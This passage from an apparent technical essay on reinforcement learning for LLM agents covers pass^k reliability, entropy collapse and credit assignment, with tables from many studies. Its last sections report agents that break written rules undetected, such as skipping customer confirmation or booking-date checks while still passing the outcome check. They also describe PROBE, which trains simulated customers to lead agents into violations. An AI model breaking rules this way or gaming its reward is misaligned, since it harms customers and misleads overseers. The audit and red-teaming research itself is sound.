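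Where the crossover was real, Yang found that a small minority of problems caused it. Training helped with hard problems on average. But on 2% to 3% of the problems that the untrained model could sometimes solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often the untrained model's most common mistake. The trained model still failed on most of these problems when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

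Training had opposite effects on two problems from a 2024 competition. The untrained model solved each on 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one on 105 attempts and the other on none. Average success on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, and pass^4 rose from almost zero to 23%. If both problems had reached 41%, pass^4 would have been only 3%.

The second of these problems behaves like the second task in the worked example, so the mechanism is real, but it matters much less for pass^k than for pass@k. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%, but a pass^4 of one in a hundred million. If training leaves the model unable to solve that problem at all, the agent's every-attempt success does not measurably change.

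### Training for too long

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, show when the narrowing happens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem. The share of the training weight on problems with seven or eight successes rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, the model improved mainly on problems it had practised. Success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but success on validation problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, pass^1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

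To prevent this, they use Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much it can still add to pass@k. In their runs, BBG skips any problem with four or more successes in eight attempts. They also cut the weight of successful attempts to 0.3.

They don't report pass^k, but their figures are enough to calculate pass^2. The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds (pass@2) equals the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both succeed (pass^2), so pass^2 is twice pass^1 minus pass@2. REINFORCE, which appears in the table, is a simpler training method than GRPO.

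| | MATH-500: pass^1 / pass^2 / pass@256 | AIME 2025: pass^1 / pass^2 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.5 / 52.8 / 96.2 | 7.4 / 3.4 / 53.3 |
| REINFORCE | 75.5 / 71.3 / 92.0 | 10.4 / 7.6 / 50.0 |
| GRPO | 77.5 / 73.3 / 93.0 | 10.8 / 6.5 / 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 69.6 / 96.6 | 9.9 / 4.7 / 63.3 |

On MATH-500, REINFORCE and BBG reached almost the same average success. The model that kept its range of solutions had a higher pass@256 but a lower pass^2 than the one that had narrowed. AIME 2025 shows a similar pattern, although its 30 problems are too few to prove much. On these mathematics tests, at least, preserving variety raised pass@k but lowered pass^k.

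These figures also show sharpening, which the agent results mostly don't. On MATH-500, the untrained model's gap between pass^1 and pass^2 was 51% of the largest gap possible for its average success rate. After GRPO it was 24%, so the model had moved much closer to solving each problem either every time or never.

### Fewer ways of being right

Training can reduce the variety of correct solutions a model finds. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of tasks with many valid answers, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points match. Its checker records which solution the model found as well as whether it was right. They measured how often two correct attempts at the same task used different solutions, before and after training a 3-billion-parameter model. This rate fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training algorithms and five kinds of task. Before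 training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After one form of training, that number was as low as 22.

This loss of variety need not make a model less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph problems, and all 1,024 were correct, giving it a perfect pass^8. In 95% of pairs of attempts at the same problem, it gave the same colouring.

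Variety may still help during training. The researchers stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. This increased the variety of solutions, pass@8, and the share of groups containing both successes and failures. They don't report every-attempt success. For the shop, an agent that always finds orders by email address works until a customer changes email address. It then helps if the agent can still use the other way of finding orders.

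### Counting the tasks a model solves reliably

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k rewards luck when k is large. One of their probability tests has only 30 different answers, and an untrained model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the model's success rate is at least τ. Cover@0.8, for example, is the share that the model solves on at least 80% of attempts.

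The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, with weights k(1−τ)^(k−1), which are largest at low thresholds. By the same reasoning, the weights for pass^k are kτ^(k−1), which are largest at high thresholds. The paper doesn't report pass^8, but Cover@0.8 is a fair stand-in because 83% of the weight for pass^8 falls on thresholds above 0.8.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms and tested it on different kinds of problem from those used in training. KL-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, preserves entropy by restraining updates to the tokens that would reduce it most. GRPO-Unlikeliness gives extra reward to correct answers to which the model assigns a low probability. Each cell gives pass^1, Cover@0.2 and Cover@0.8 as percentages.

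| | Integration problems | OMEGA, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.7 / 55.7 / 39.7 | 8.3 / 14.9 / 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 / 66.0 / 48.7 | 17.9 / 22.7 / 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 / 57.7 / 48.0 | 18.0 / 20.3 / 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 / 60.0 / 55.7 | 18.4 / 22.7 / 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 / 62.0 / 56.3 | 28.3 / 33.6 / 23.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0 / 51.7 / 34.0 | 17.0 / 20.9 / 11.9 |

On OMEGA, every method raised the share of problems solved reliably from about 1% to at least 12%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only sharpens existing behaviour. The untrained model had a success rate of at least 20% on only 15% of these problems, while the model trained with KL-Cov had a success rate of at least 80% on 23% of them.

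On the integration problems, GRPO and KL-Cov differed by only about one point in pass^1, but KL-Cov solved 56% of the problems reliably and GRPO 49%. GRPO left 17% of problems between the two thresholds, about the same as before training, while KL-Cov left 6%. KL-Cov, which protects entropy during training, thus produced the more all-or-nothing model. Protecting entropy can't be the whole reason, because PPO did nearly as well without it, and the bonus for improbable answers left the model less reliable than before training.

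### When entropy misses the problem

High average entropy can hide a collapse in an agent's reasoning. *RAGEN-2* describes agents whose reasoning varies between attempts but hardly depends on the task, and calls this template collapse. The shop's agent might write "I'll look carefully at the details of this request" in a dozen wordings, whether the customer wants a refund or a new address. The varied wording keeps its entropy high, although its reasoning no longer reflects what the customer asked.

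The paper splits the total variety of reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the task and its history so far, and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning within a single task, which ordinary entropy metrics track. I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about the task. The researchers estimate it by calculating the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning under each task in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, its own task should usually score highest. After a full template collapse, the correct task in a batch of 64 would score highest only 1 time in 64.

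Across the experiments, which included planning, web navigation and running code, the best such measure correlated at +0.39 with final performance. Entropy measures correlated weakly and negatively, from −0.11 to −0.14. Although 0.39 is modest, these results suggest that entropy alone is a poor guide to whether an agent is learning.

The suggested cause is the lost signal described earlier. When nearly all attempts in a group get the same reward, the update is dominated by an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model, and neither depends on getting the task right. Over many such updates, the agent's reasoning drifts towards text that suits any task. An entropy bonus may therefore keep the reasoning looking varied while the agent becomes worse at telling requests apart. The paper reports average performance, so the effect on pass^k is unknown.

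Entropy can mislead in mathematics too. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that training sometimes raised the entropy of individual tokens while the final answers converged on fewer possibilities. With up to 16,384 attempts per problem, one 1.5-billion-parameter model found 48 solutions after training that it had not found before, but no longer found 175 that it had.

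### Whether keeping entropy high helps

If entropy collapse keeps an agent stuck in its early habits, preserving entropy during training should make it succeed more often. Petrenko and colleagues tested this on AppWorld with 90 training tasks, a normal test set of 168 tasks and a harder one of 417. Each figure below is the average of three training runs. The entropy change compares the best checkpoint with the model before training.

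| | Qwen3-8B: normal / hard | Entropy change | Qwen3-32B: normal / hard | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% / 21% | −64% | 67% / 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 48% / 26% | −6% | 71% / 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% / 25% | −9% | 73% / 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 51% / 28% | +40% | 73% / 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% / 30% | −2% | 78% / 58% | +102% |
| RLOO | 53% / 32% | +4% | 77% / 61% | −36% |

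REPO-R is GRPO with scores adjusted to favour rare correct tokens. DAPO allows larger increases than decreases in a token's probability, and ADAPO varies that allowance to keep entropy near its starting level. RLOO makes only one update from each batch of attempts, so every update uses attempts from the current model.

Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO is the cleanest comparison because little else changes, and it raised success by two to five points. The differences between algorithms are larger, but the algorithms differ in more than entropy. RLOO did best on the harder test with the larger model even though its entropy fell by a third, while DAPO's entropy roughly quadrupled and it did not get the best score. With an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO's entropy collapsed instead, but four algorithms still scored between 72% and 75% on the normal test.

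Rounding errors may cause some entropy collapses. Common training software stores probabilities in a 16-bit format. The resulting errors changed how the algorithm treated fewer than one token in a thousand, but they made it harder for unlikely tokens to gain probability. When researchers corrected the errors and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy rose during training instead of collapsing.

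Entropy collapse seems to make an agent harder to correct later. Models first trained on mathematics with GRPO went on to learn AppWorld much less well than models whose first training had preserved entropy. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, reports similar evidence. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, entropy collapsed within about 40 steps and accuracy levelled off. With a small penalty that faded out after 80 steps, accuracy kept rising, and so did the accuracy of the most common answer in 16 attempts. The accuracy of the most common answer is close to the share of tasks on which the agent's favoured behaviour is right, and sharpening cannot raise pass^k above that share.

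None of this work measures pass^k for agents. The closest evidence comes from AEPO, the entropy-balancing algorithm in the earlier before-and-after comparison, which had a higher average pass^k than GRPO in five of ten cases. The effect on pass^k probably depends on when and where the method preserves variety. While an agent is still learning, variety lets it discover better behaviour than it started with. Once the right behaviour is the most likely, any remaining variety that affects the outcome lowers pass^k.

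Methods that control sharpening for the sake of pass@k preserve variety in the wrong place for this purpose. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. They prove that training on pass@k has the same solution as ordinary training with a separate penalty for each task, equal to β divided by the task's pass@k weight:

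β / (k(1 − p)^(k−1))

where p is the task's success rate at the end of training. With k = 4, the penalty is 250 times β for a task that ends at 0.9, and about a third of β for one that ends at 0.1. The method therefore holds back tasks that the model nearly always solves and lets it change freely on hard ones. In tests on mathematics and code, it usually gave up some of the gain in single-attempt success and did better when the model had many attempts.

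Using the pass^k weight in the formula instead swaps the two penalties. Training for pass^k would sharpen an agent's behaviour most on the tasks where training for pass@k prevents sharpening.

A developer could have both by keeping an agent's entropy high while it learns and letting it fall in the final steps of training, or by sampling at a lower temperature once the agent is in use. The shop's agent would try several ways of handling a refund in training and then keep to the one that worked. This idea rests on Petrenko and colleagues' finding that entropy over the whole of training mattered more than entropy at the end. Runs that differed only in their last steps performed about equally well.

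## The argument that episodes teach too little about single decisions

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. Suppose the lamp refund takes 30 steps, counting every lookup, message and database change, and the agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of them. It then has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of completing the refund once and a 9% chance (0.99^240) of completing it on all eight attempts. Under this model, getting a 30-step task right eight times in a row is as hard as getting a 240-step task right once. A pass^8 of 90% would require an error rate of 0.044%, or about one fatal mistake in 2,300 steps. By this explanation, pass^k stays low because training on outcomes does not make single decisions nearly that accurate.

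### How small errors compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out the two assumptions behind this arithmetic. Every step has the same independent chance of being right, and the agent never corrects an error, so one mistake ruins the attempt. If q is the accuracy of a single step, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is then

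ln s / ln q

An agent with 99% per-step accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it complete tasks ten times as long just as reliably.

Neither assumption holds exactly. If all tasks were equally long and every step equally risky, an agent would fail equally often on every task, and its consistency gap would be the largest possible for its average. The trained agents measured earlier had gaps of 11% to 78% of that maximum, so some tasks evidently contain steps that are much riskier than others.

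Recovering from errors matters even more. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order can notice the mistake and open the right one. The table assumes the same 1% error rate and 30 steps, but the agent repairs some of its errors.

| Share of errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per step | One attempt succeeds | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 74% | 9% |
| Half | 0.5% | 86% | 30% |
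| 90% | 0.1% | 97% | 79% |

Training can therefore raise pass^k by making errors rarer or by making repairs more common.

The argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that agents train on shorter tasks than they later face. The second is that one reward for a whole attempt, however long, can't separate its good steps from its bad ones.

### Whether training episodes are too short

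Trainers cap the number of turns in an attempt to save time and memory, and the caps vary widely. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent with at most five search rounds per question. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents for web research, allowed up to 60 tool turns.

| Training run | Task | Most turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
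| Zhai and colleagues | Questions that need searches | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Navigation | 6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Coding, database queries | 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls (BFCL) | 24 |
| Chen and colleagues | τ²-Bench | 30 |
| Modecrua and colleagues | Airline customer service | 40 |
| *TRACE* | Web research | 60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | FrozenLake | 70 |

These training limits mostly match the tests used afterwards. Zhu and colleagues, for example, test their agents with the same maximum number of turns as in training, as do Zhai and colleagues. If an agent trains on conversations of the same kind and length as those in τ²-Bench and still fails one attempt in three, the failures are not due to short training episodes. The short-episode claim could still hold for tasks with hundreds of steps, but none of these studies tests an agent well beyond its training limit. Zhai and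 colleagues list that experiment among their most urgent follow-ups.

Sinha and colleagues show that length alone can make a model fail, even when every step is trivial. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

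The decline came partly from the growing length of the conversation and partly from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues replaced earlier answers with wrong ones, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. They call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse after a history full of errors.

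Self-conditioning makes an agent that has just made a mistake more likely to make another, which makes recovery harder. It can't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because a flawless run contains no earlier errors.

Training on outcomes may reduce self-conditioning. Qwen3's thinking models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not self-condition even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training may have made the models less likely to merely continue the preceding text, or that the models may benefit from starting each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns also helped the models that don't reason first, which favours the second explanation.

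Reasoning models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. When asked to add up many words, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Their makers have since replaced all three of these 2025 models. If GPT-5's errors were independent, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error per 10,000 steps, but it would still get all eight of eight such sums right only 17% of the time.

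### One score for thirty decisions

Credit assignment means working out which decisions led to a result. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, it can distinguish good decisions from bad ones only by averaging over many attempts. In the 30-step refund with a 1% error rate at each step, about 74% of attempts in a large group succeed, so a success scores +0.59 and a failure scores −1.69.

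A sound decision then scores only +0.017 on average, but either +0.59 or −1.69 on any one attempt. The trainer would need more than 3,000 attempts through the same decision before that average exceeded its standard error. The fatal mistake scores −1.69 every time, but at any given step it appears in only one attempt in a hundred.

Recovery from mistakes makes the signal even less informative. If the agent opens the wrong order, notices and then opens the right one, the refund succeeds, and every action in the episode gets +0.59, including opening the wrong order. The reward discourages repairable mistakes only to the extent that repairs fail.

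### What training changes in single steps

If the single-score claim is right, training could raise an agent's success rate without improving its individual decisions. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues mentioned earlier tests this. They collected situations from the middle of attempts, half made by the untrained model and half by the trained one. In each situation, both models proposed 16 next actions, and the researchers averaged the quality of each model's proposals.

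Measuring the quality of a single action is usually hard, so the paper uses two tasks where it can be done. In FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, a program can calculate the exact value of each move, assuming the player moves perfectly afterward. In the coding task, the agent submits a program on each turn and sees which tests it fails, so each submission is scored by the share of tests it passes.

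They then repeated the comparison just after an error. In FrozenLake they inserted a random move that took the player further from the goal. In the coding task they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model acts better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Untrained model succeeds after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
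| Trained model succeeds after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

In ordinary situations the trained model's actions were, on average, slightly worse than the untrained model's. Its advantage came from its actions after something had gone wrong. It also recovered from errors more often on a third task, BFCL, which tests calls to software tools. Given 191 partial attempts that contained a failed tool call, the trained model fixed the call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

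Zhu and colleagues tracked a coding run with two measures, the reward for whole attempts and the average quality of single actions in 512 fixed situations. Over the run, the reward rose by 0.331 while average action quality fell by 0.097, so the agent was succeeding more often even though its typical next action got worse.

These results count against the short-episode claim. An agent with too little practice at long tasks should do well early in an attempt and badly late. The trained model instead started level with or behind the untrained model and pulled ahead as the attempt went on. The gain also depended on having enough turns. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 on the coding task from 56.8% to 66.5% when it had all ten turns, but lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5% when it had a quarter of them. Every coding problem can in principle be solved in one turn, so the tight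 limit did not make the tasks impossible.

These results support the single-score claim, because a reward that identified good steps should have improved them. The actual reward gave the same score to successes without mistakes and successes where the agent corrected its mistakes, and training produced more of the second kind.

The evidence has weaknesses. Scoring each program by the tests it passes treats every submission as final, although an agent with turns to spare may reasonably submit a rough version to see what fails. The 512 fixed situations came from the untrained model's attempts, and the trained model may rarely reach them. Zhu and colleagues describe their error situations as stand-ins rather than true examples. But the exact values in FrozenLake avoid the first problem, and the trained model did worse there too.

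### Mistakes that can't be undone

Recovery only helps if the agent can undo the mistake. Suppose 29 of the refund's 30 steps are lookups and messages that the agent can repeat, and the last step sends the money, which the agent can't take back. Each step still has a 1% chance of error. Even if the agent repairs every mistake except a wrong payment, it can succeed on at most 99% of attempts, which limits its pass^8 to 92%.

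Training could even lower every-attempt reliability. If the agent became perfect at recovery but its error rate on the payment rose from 1% to 2%, its pass^8 could be at most 85%. Its average success might still rise a great deal if it had previously failed on many lookups. Zhu and colleagues likewise warn that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better individual actions in financial and database operations.

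Nobody has repeated the action-by-action comparison on τ²-Bench, so it is unknown whether training makes a customer-service agent's irreversible actions worse or only fails to improve them.

### A search agent that gained range but lost reliability

Zhai and colleagues found a case in which training extended what an agent could do without making it more reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on others, giving it 64 attempts at each. The test included 100 bridge questions, such as one that asks for the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find who the director is before it can search for the nationality.

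| Bridge questions | One attempt | At least one of 4 | At least one of 16 | At least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Trained | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |

The trained agent did slightly worse than the untrained agent with one attempt and better with many. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where training helped with one attempt and hurt with many. The differences between the two agents are small. Zhai and colleagues call the single-attempt results "essentially tied", and with 64 attempts, the trained agent solved five questions that the untrained agent missed and missed one that the untrained agent solved.

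They don't report pass^k, but it was probably lower for the trained agent, which had fewer successes in total and had them spread over more questions.

In all five newly solved questions, the untrained agent found the right first paragraph but failed to use it. It reworded its first search, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name. The trained agent usually copied the name from the paragraph into its next search. So outcome rewards can improve a particular decision, at least when that decision mainly determines whether the agent succeeds.

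On another 100 questions, which ask the agent to compare two things and need two independent searches, the effect of training depended on the turn limit. With two turns, the untrained agent answered 31.6% correctly on one attempt and the trained agent 29.9%. With five turns, the untrained agent fell to 18.6%, while the trained agent fell only to 27.8%. Training mainly kept the agent from going wrong when it had more turns than it needed, which fits the resilience that Zhu and colleagues measured on other tasks.

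### Practising with fewer turns

If spare turns let an agent succeed by repairing its mistakes, giving it fewer turns should make its early decisions matter more. Zhu and colleagues limit turns with a method called BudgetMix. For each group of attempts, it picks a random turn limit from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the usual maximum, and tells the agent how many turns remain. An attempt that runs out of turns gets a reward of zero. The rest of the training is unchanged.

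The table gives pass@8 for the 4-billion-parameter model, first with a quarter of the usual turns and then with all of them.

| | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 / 61.6 | 28.7 / 72.4 | 37.6 / 73.5 |
| Coding | 34.0 / 48.3 | 29.2 / 59.0 | 38.1 / 61.2 |
| Tool calls | 3.0 / 26.4 | 2.5 / 30.2 | 8.5 / 30.8 |
| Database queries | 23.1 / 33.5 | 23.1 / 46.0 | 28.9 / 47.5 |

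Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix raised pass@8 by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and by 1.3 points with all of them. The quality of single actions held steady or improved slightly during training instead of falling.

This is further evidence against the short-episode claim, since shortening many training attempts improved the agents with almost no loss of performance at full length. But a turn limit penalises slow repairs rather than dangerous mistakes. An agent that sends the refund to the wrong card on its third turn fails under any limit, and BudgetMix doesn't help the trainer identify which turn caused the failure. The results are also for pass@8, so they don't show whether the method makes an agent succeed every time.

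### Rewarding each step

A more direct remedy is to score every step, though how well that works depends on how accurate the scores are. In FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues rewarded each move by its exact value, and the trained model then kept its advantage at tight turn limits. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, does not need to be given those values. It compares actions that different attempts took from the same situation to find which led to success more often. With a quarter of the usual turns, it reached 38.4% in FrozenLake, compared with 28.7% for GRPO.

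That advantage disappeared on more realistic tasks. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO scored 28.8% on coding and GRPO 29.2%. A player on a small grid often returns to the same square, but two coding attempts rarely produce the same program and customer conversations rarely repeat exactly, which leaves little to compare. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade each action from 0 to 10, and found that even this strong model could not supply consistently good step rewards.

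Poor step rewards can make an agent worse, even when they look sensible. Modecrua and colleagues first gave an airline agent 1.0 for a tool call that matched the reference solution, at least 0.5 for a partial match, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database, with small penalties for errors and repeated calls. Adding these rewards to turn-by-turn training cut the 30-billion-parameter model's pass^1 from 68% to 54% and its pass^4 from 44% to 28%.

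The trainer meant the reward of 0.3 to encourage lookups, but the algorithm ended up discouraging them. Successful and failed attempts contained lookups almost equally often, so comparing attempts within a group turned the reward into a score of only about +0.05. The algorithm also added an outcome score of around −0.87 to every turn of a failed attempt, which left lookups with an average score of −0.65.

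*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the tool calls made for a question have a negative average score. Its correction adds the same amount to each score to bring the average to zero. This preserves the differences between good and bad attempts without pushing the agent away from tools altogether.

Modecrua and colleagues' own solution, iterative reward calibration, sets rewards from data. They sorted the turns of 5,952 attempts into types and measured how strongly each type correlated with success. Exact matches with the reference solution appeared in 68.4% of successful attempts and 1.3% of failed ones, so they kept their full reward. Lookups made no difference, so their reward dropped to zero. The reward for database changes outside the reference solution went from +0.1 to −0.1. They then checked that the final scores had the intended sign, and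 repeated the process two or three times.

They also kept the outcome from outweighing the step rewards by discounting it on early turns and reducing its separate contribution to 30%. With the original rewards, the new formula brought only a partial recovery, to a pass^1 of 56.5% and a pass^4 of 32%. Calibrating the rewards as well raised these to the 69.5% and 53% given earlier.

Better aim explains only part of this. Modecrua and colleagues estimate that 70% of the original 14-point loss came from a lower learning rate in the run with step rewards, 25% from updates spread over turns that don't affect the result, and only 5% from scores that pointed the wrong way. Outcome rewards had an unplanned advantage because attempts tended to look alike on routine turns, which produced no update. As a result, 86% of the remaining signal fell on turns where right and wrong actions diverged, compared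 with 48% under the original step rewards.

Calibration also needs a reference solution for every training task. A shop could write one for a standard refund, but not easily for every request customers might make.

### Finding the responsible step

The step where an error shows up may not be the one that caused it. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants item A and insists on paying by gift card. The agent selects item B by mistake, checks B's stock, and continues with B even after a tool reveals the mismatch. It then switches to A but charges a credit card.

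Checking the stock was reasonable given the information the agent had, so the blame belongs to the later decision to carry on after the mismatch became visible. ECHO uses a second language model to make this distinction. That model reads the whole attempt to find possible errors, but judges each action using only what the agent could see at the time. If two decisions contributed to the same bad consequence, they share one penalty.

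ECHO also limits the credit for repairing an error to a fraction of the penalty for making it. If the credit were larger than the penalty, an agent could gain by creating problems and solving them. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, the fraction must be no more than two thirds to meet Diao and colleagues' condition for ruling out a net gain. Ordinary outcome rewards have no such limit, and Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents got better at repairing errors but not at avoiding them suggests that the limit matters.

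An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ECHO scored 50.6% on τ-bench and 40.6% on τ²-Bench, up from 36.7% and 26.4% before training. The best competing models scored 49.1% and 40.2%. Other groups trained those models in their own environments, so this comparison can't show how much the treatment of errors contributed. Diao and colleagues report overall scores rather than pass^k.

### Correcting the decisive step

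Chen and colleagues noticed that many failed attempts went wrong through one small early error, such as trying to operate the customer's phone in telecom. Their method, rollout-time intervention, corrects such errors during training. It works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. If any succeeds, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the agent tries again while a checker watches each step. The checker can see what the task requires, and objects only to errors likely to ruin the attempt.
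3. A corrector rewrites the faulty step in the agent's own style, using only reasons that the agent could have found in the conversation.
4. A verifier rejects corrections that reveal hidden information or invent facts. A filter then removes those that the agent would have been very unlikely to write itself.
5. If the corrected attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the eight failures. Words that the correction made much more likely get extra weight in the update.

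The same model fills every role, including making the corrections. When a much larger model made the corrections instead, results on a set of hard office and research tasks were worse, apparently because its corrections were less like anything the agent would have written.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including versions of the method with one part removed.

| | Telecom: pass^1 / pass^4 | Navigation: pass^1 / pass^4 |
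|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.8 / 10.5 | 35.3 / 24.7 |
| Full intervention | 61.4 / 31.6 | 57.3 / 39.3 |
| Without the verifier | 38.6 / 14.9 | 26.0 / 7.3 |
| Without the filter | 54.4 / 18.4 | 50.0 / 24.0 |
| Without the extra weight | 60.5 / 20.2 | 55.3 / 33.3 |

The method tripled pass^4 in telecom, from 12 of the 114 tasks to 36. Much of the gain came from higher average success. The consistency gap grew from 26 to 30 points, but it shrank from 75% to 63% of the largest gap possible for the agent's average success.

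In telecom, removing the extra weight on the decisive words changed average success (pass^1) by less than a point but cut every-attempt success (pass^4) from 31.6% to 20.2%, or from 36 tasks to 23. The two agents' training differed only in how strongly the update concentrated on those words. Navigation shows a smaller difference in the same direction. These are single training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference, but this is the most direct evidence that better credit assignment makes an agent more consistent.

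Without the verifier, many corrections relied on information that the agent would not have when working alone. The agent learns little from a correct action if nothing in the conversation could have led to it. In navigation, the result without the verifier was worse than ordinary GRPO.

Intervention helped less where the agent was already good. It raised the stronger Qwen3.5-9B's pass^1 from 95.6% under GRPO to 96.5% in telecom, and from 71.3% to 74.7% in navigation. On the 20 hard tasks, where the agent had more to learn, the score rose from 52.5% to 85%.

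The method acts only when every attempt fails, so it would never correct the agent that gets the lamp refund right six times out of eight. Extending it to single failures in otherwise successful groups could test the single-score claim, because such failures make pass^k lower than pass^1. The extended method would still need information about what each task requires. In retail and airline, the checker also flags database changes made without the customer's explicit confirmation, so part of the improvement there may come from teaching the agent its written rules.

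## The argument that rule violations give too little signal

The automatic check catches only some violations of the shop's written rules. If the agent refunds the lamp without the required confirmation, the check misses the violation and the attempt still earns a reward of 1. If it refunds a sale item, which the rules forbid, the records are wrong and the reward is 0. By this explanation, training on outcomes leaves agents unreliable because it never penalises the violations that the check misses, and the ones the check catches seldom occur during training.

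### Why hidden violations can't lower the score

Training and testing usually apply the same check to an attempt's final result, so a violation that the check misses in training is missed in testing too. An agent's measured pass^k stays the same however often it skips the confirmation. Hidden violations make an agent's true reliability lower than its score, but they can't explain why the score is low.

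The difference can be large. An agent that issues the correct refund for the lamp on 95% of attempts has a measured pass^8 of 66%. If it skips the confirmation in one out of ten of those successes, it gets both the refund and the confirmation right on only 85.5% of attempts, and its true pass^8 is 29%.

A habit of skipping checks can still cause failures on other tasks. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who wants to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours, and some agents cancel without looking up the booking date. This leaves the database wrong only when the customer is lying, so outcome rewards would teach the agent to look up the date only if enough simulated customers lied in training.

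### How common hidden violations are

Rabinovich and colleagues looked for hidden violations with ToolGuard, which turns written rules into short programs. Before a database change, each program looks up the facts its rule depends on. If the agent never obtained those facts from any tool, but the database still ended up correct, the run counts as a near miss. Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. GPT-5's chat model had the fewest visible violations and the highest share of near misses, so a good record on scored violations is a poor guide to hidden ones.

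These rates depend on the search program used for the audit. One written by Claude Sonnet 4 agreed perfectly with a human annotator on about 400 runs, while one written by GPT-5.1 Codex raised mostly false alarms. The step agents most often skipped was checking a flight's status. The researchers had added a tool for that check to the benchmark, so the rate might differ in the original version.

Another audit found violations at a similar rate. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) cites 98 successful airline runs by an open Gemma model, 17 of which broke a written rule. The two audits cover different rules, and Rabinovich and colleagues leave out customer confirmation. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents a more general tool that extracts the rules from an agent's instructions and checks all of the agent's messages and actions against them.

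A fixed set of test conversations can miss most of the rules an agent can break. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play customers whose plausible requests lead a flight-booking agent to break rules. The model got the agent to break 55% of 20 rules at least once, compared with 5% for scripted conversations. This shows how many rules the agent can break, but not how often it breaks them with ordinary customers.

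### Scored violations that seldom occur

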